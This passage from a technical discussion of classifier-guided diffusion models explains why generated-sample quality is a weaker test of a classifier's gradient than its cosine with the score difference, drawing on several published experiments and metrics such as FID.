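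Two changes made the same classifier an effective guide. Vaeth and colleagues first passed each noisy image through one denoising step and differentiated through both networks. They then replaced each gradient with a running average over the previous steps. The resulting faces had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 13.9 from real faces of the target class, better than with the noise-trained classifier. On synthetic pictures of sports balls, this distance fell from 155.2 without guidance to 18.5, and the share of images classified as the target ball rose from 30% to 91%. The guiding classifier also assigned these labels, so the 91% partly measures how well the generator produced images that this classifier assigns to the target class.

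### Why sampling is the weaker test

The main problem is that good samples can reflect the whole procedure more than the classifier. The repaired classifier's raw gradients on noisy images were useless, but it produced good faces after a diffusion model had denoised its inputs and a running average had smoothed its gradients. In the earlier *GradCheck* experiment, Vaeth and colleagues obtained a similar result by combining the denoising step with Adam. The classifier trained on clean images then reached a distance of 24.3, compared with 26.6 for the noise-trained one, although 64 images per test are too few for a reliable comparison.

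Sampling can also be insensitive to gradient errors that a cosine would reveal. Langevin sampling generates images by repeatedly taking a small step along the estimated score and adding a little noise. Suppose the unconditional score is exact and the classifier's probability has a small, high-frequency ripple. With sufficiently small steps at a fixed noise level, the distribution of the images converges to a density proportional to p(x; σ) p̂(c | x; σ). This differs from the correct density only by the factor 1 + δ sin(n x₁). If δ is 0.001, the samples follow almost the correct distribution, even where the gradient points the wrong way. Larger steps make the gradient errors matter more, so the result also depends on the sampler.

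Measures of sample quality can also stay high when the gradient has large errors. On the crescents, Chao and colleagues multiplied the ordinary classifier's gradient by a constant, as image generators often do. The average gradient error for one class rose from 0.190 to 2.730, yet precision increased from 0.94 to 0.95 and recall fell only from 1.00 to 0.97. Scaling doesn't change the gradient's direction, so it wouldn't have affected a cosine.

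Different vectors can also give nearly equal results. Bojan and colleagues corrected half-finished CIFAR-10 images with either a score model or the gradient of an adversarially trained classifier, which had learned to distinguish half-finished generated images from real images at the same stage. The score model lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 4.34 to 3.37, and the classifier gradient lowered it to 3.47. Without adversarial training, the classifier's gradients became unstable and additional corrections helped inconsistently. Adversarial training evidently made the gradient more useful, but the similar FIDs do not show that it pointed in the same direction as the score.

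Some faulty gradients may even improve scores on the usual quality measures. Kawar and colleagues note that Ho and Salimans suggested following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack on the Inception network, which is used to compute both the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance. A guided generator could then score better without producing better pictures. Human raters avoid this problem, but they judge realism and fit to the label, not whether the generator covers the class in the right proportions.

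Poor samples are also ambiguous because, even when the classifier's gradient has the right direction, it may be too long, the step size may be unsuitable or the diffusion model may be inaccurate. The cosine between the classifier's gradient and the score difference is more specific because it tests one vector at a known image and noise level, although errors in the diffusion model still affect it.

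Sampling has an advantage over the cosine because it tests the gradient's length as well as its direction, at every noise level the generator passes through. A strict version of this test would use an unconditional diffusion model, the classifier's raw gradient and a fixed strength of 1. Researchers would evaluate the generated images with an independent classifier and measure how well the images cover the real images of the class. The benchmark would be images generated with the same sampler and starting noise, but with the diffusion model's own score difference in place of the classifier's gradient.
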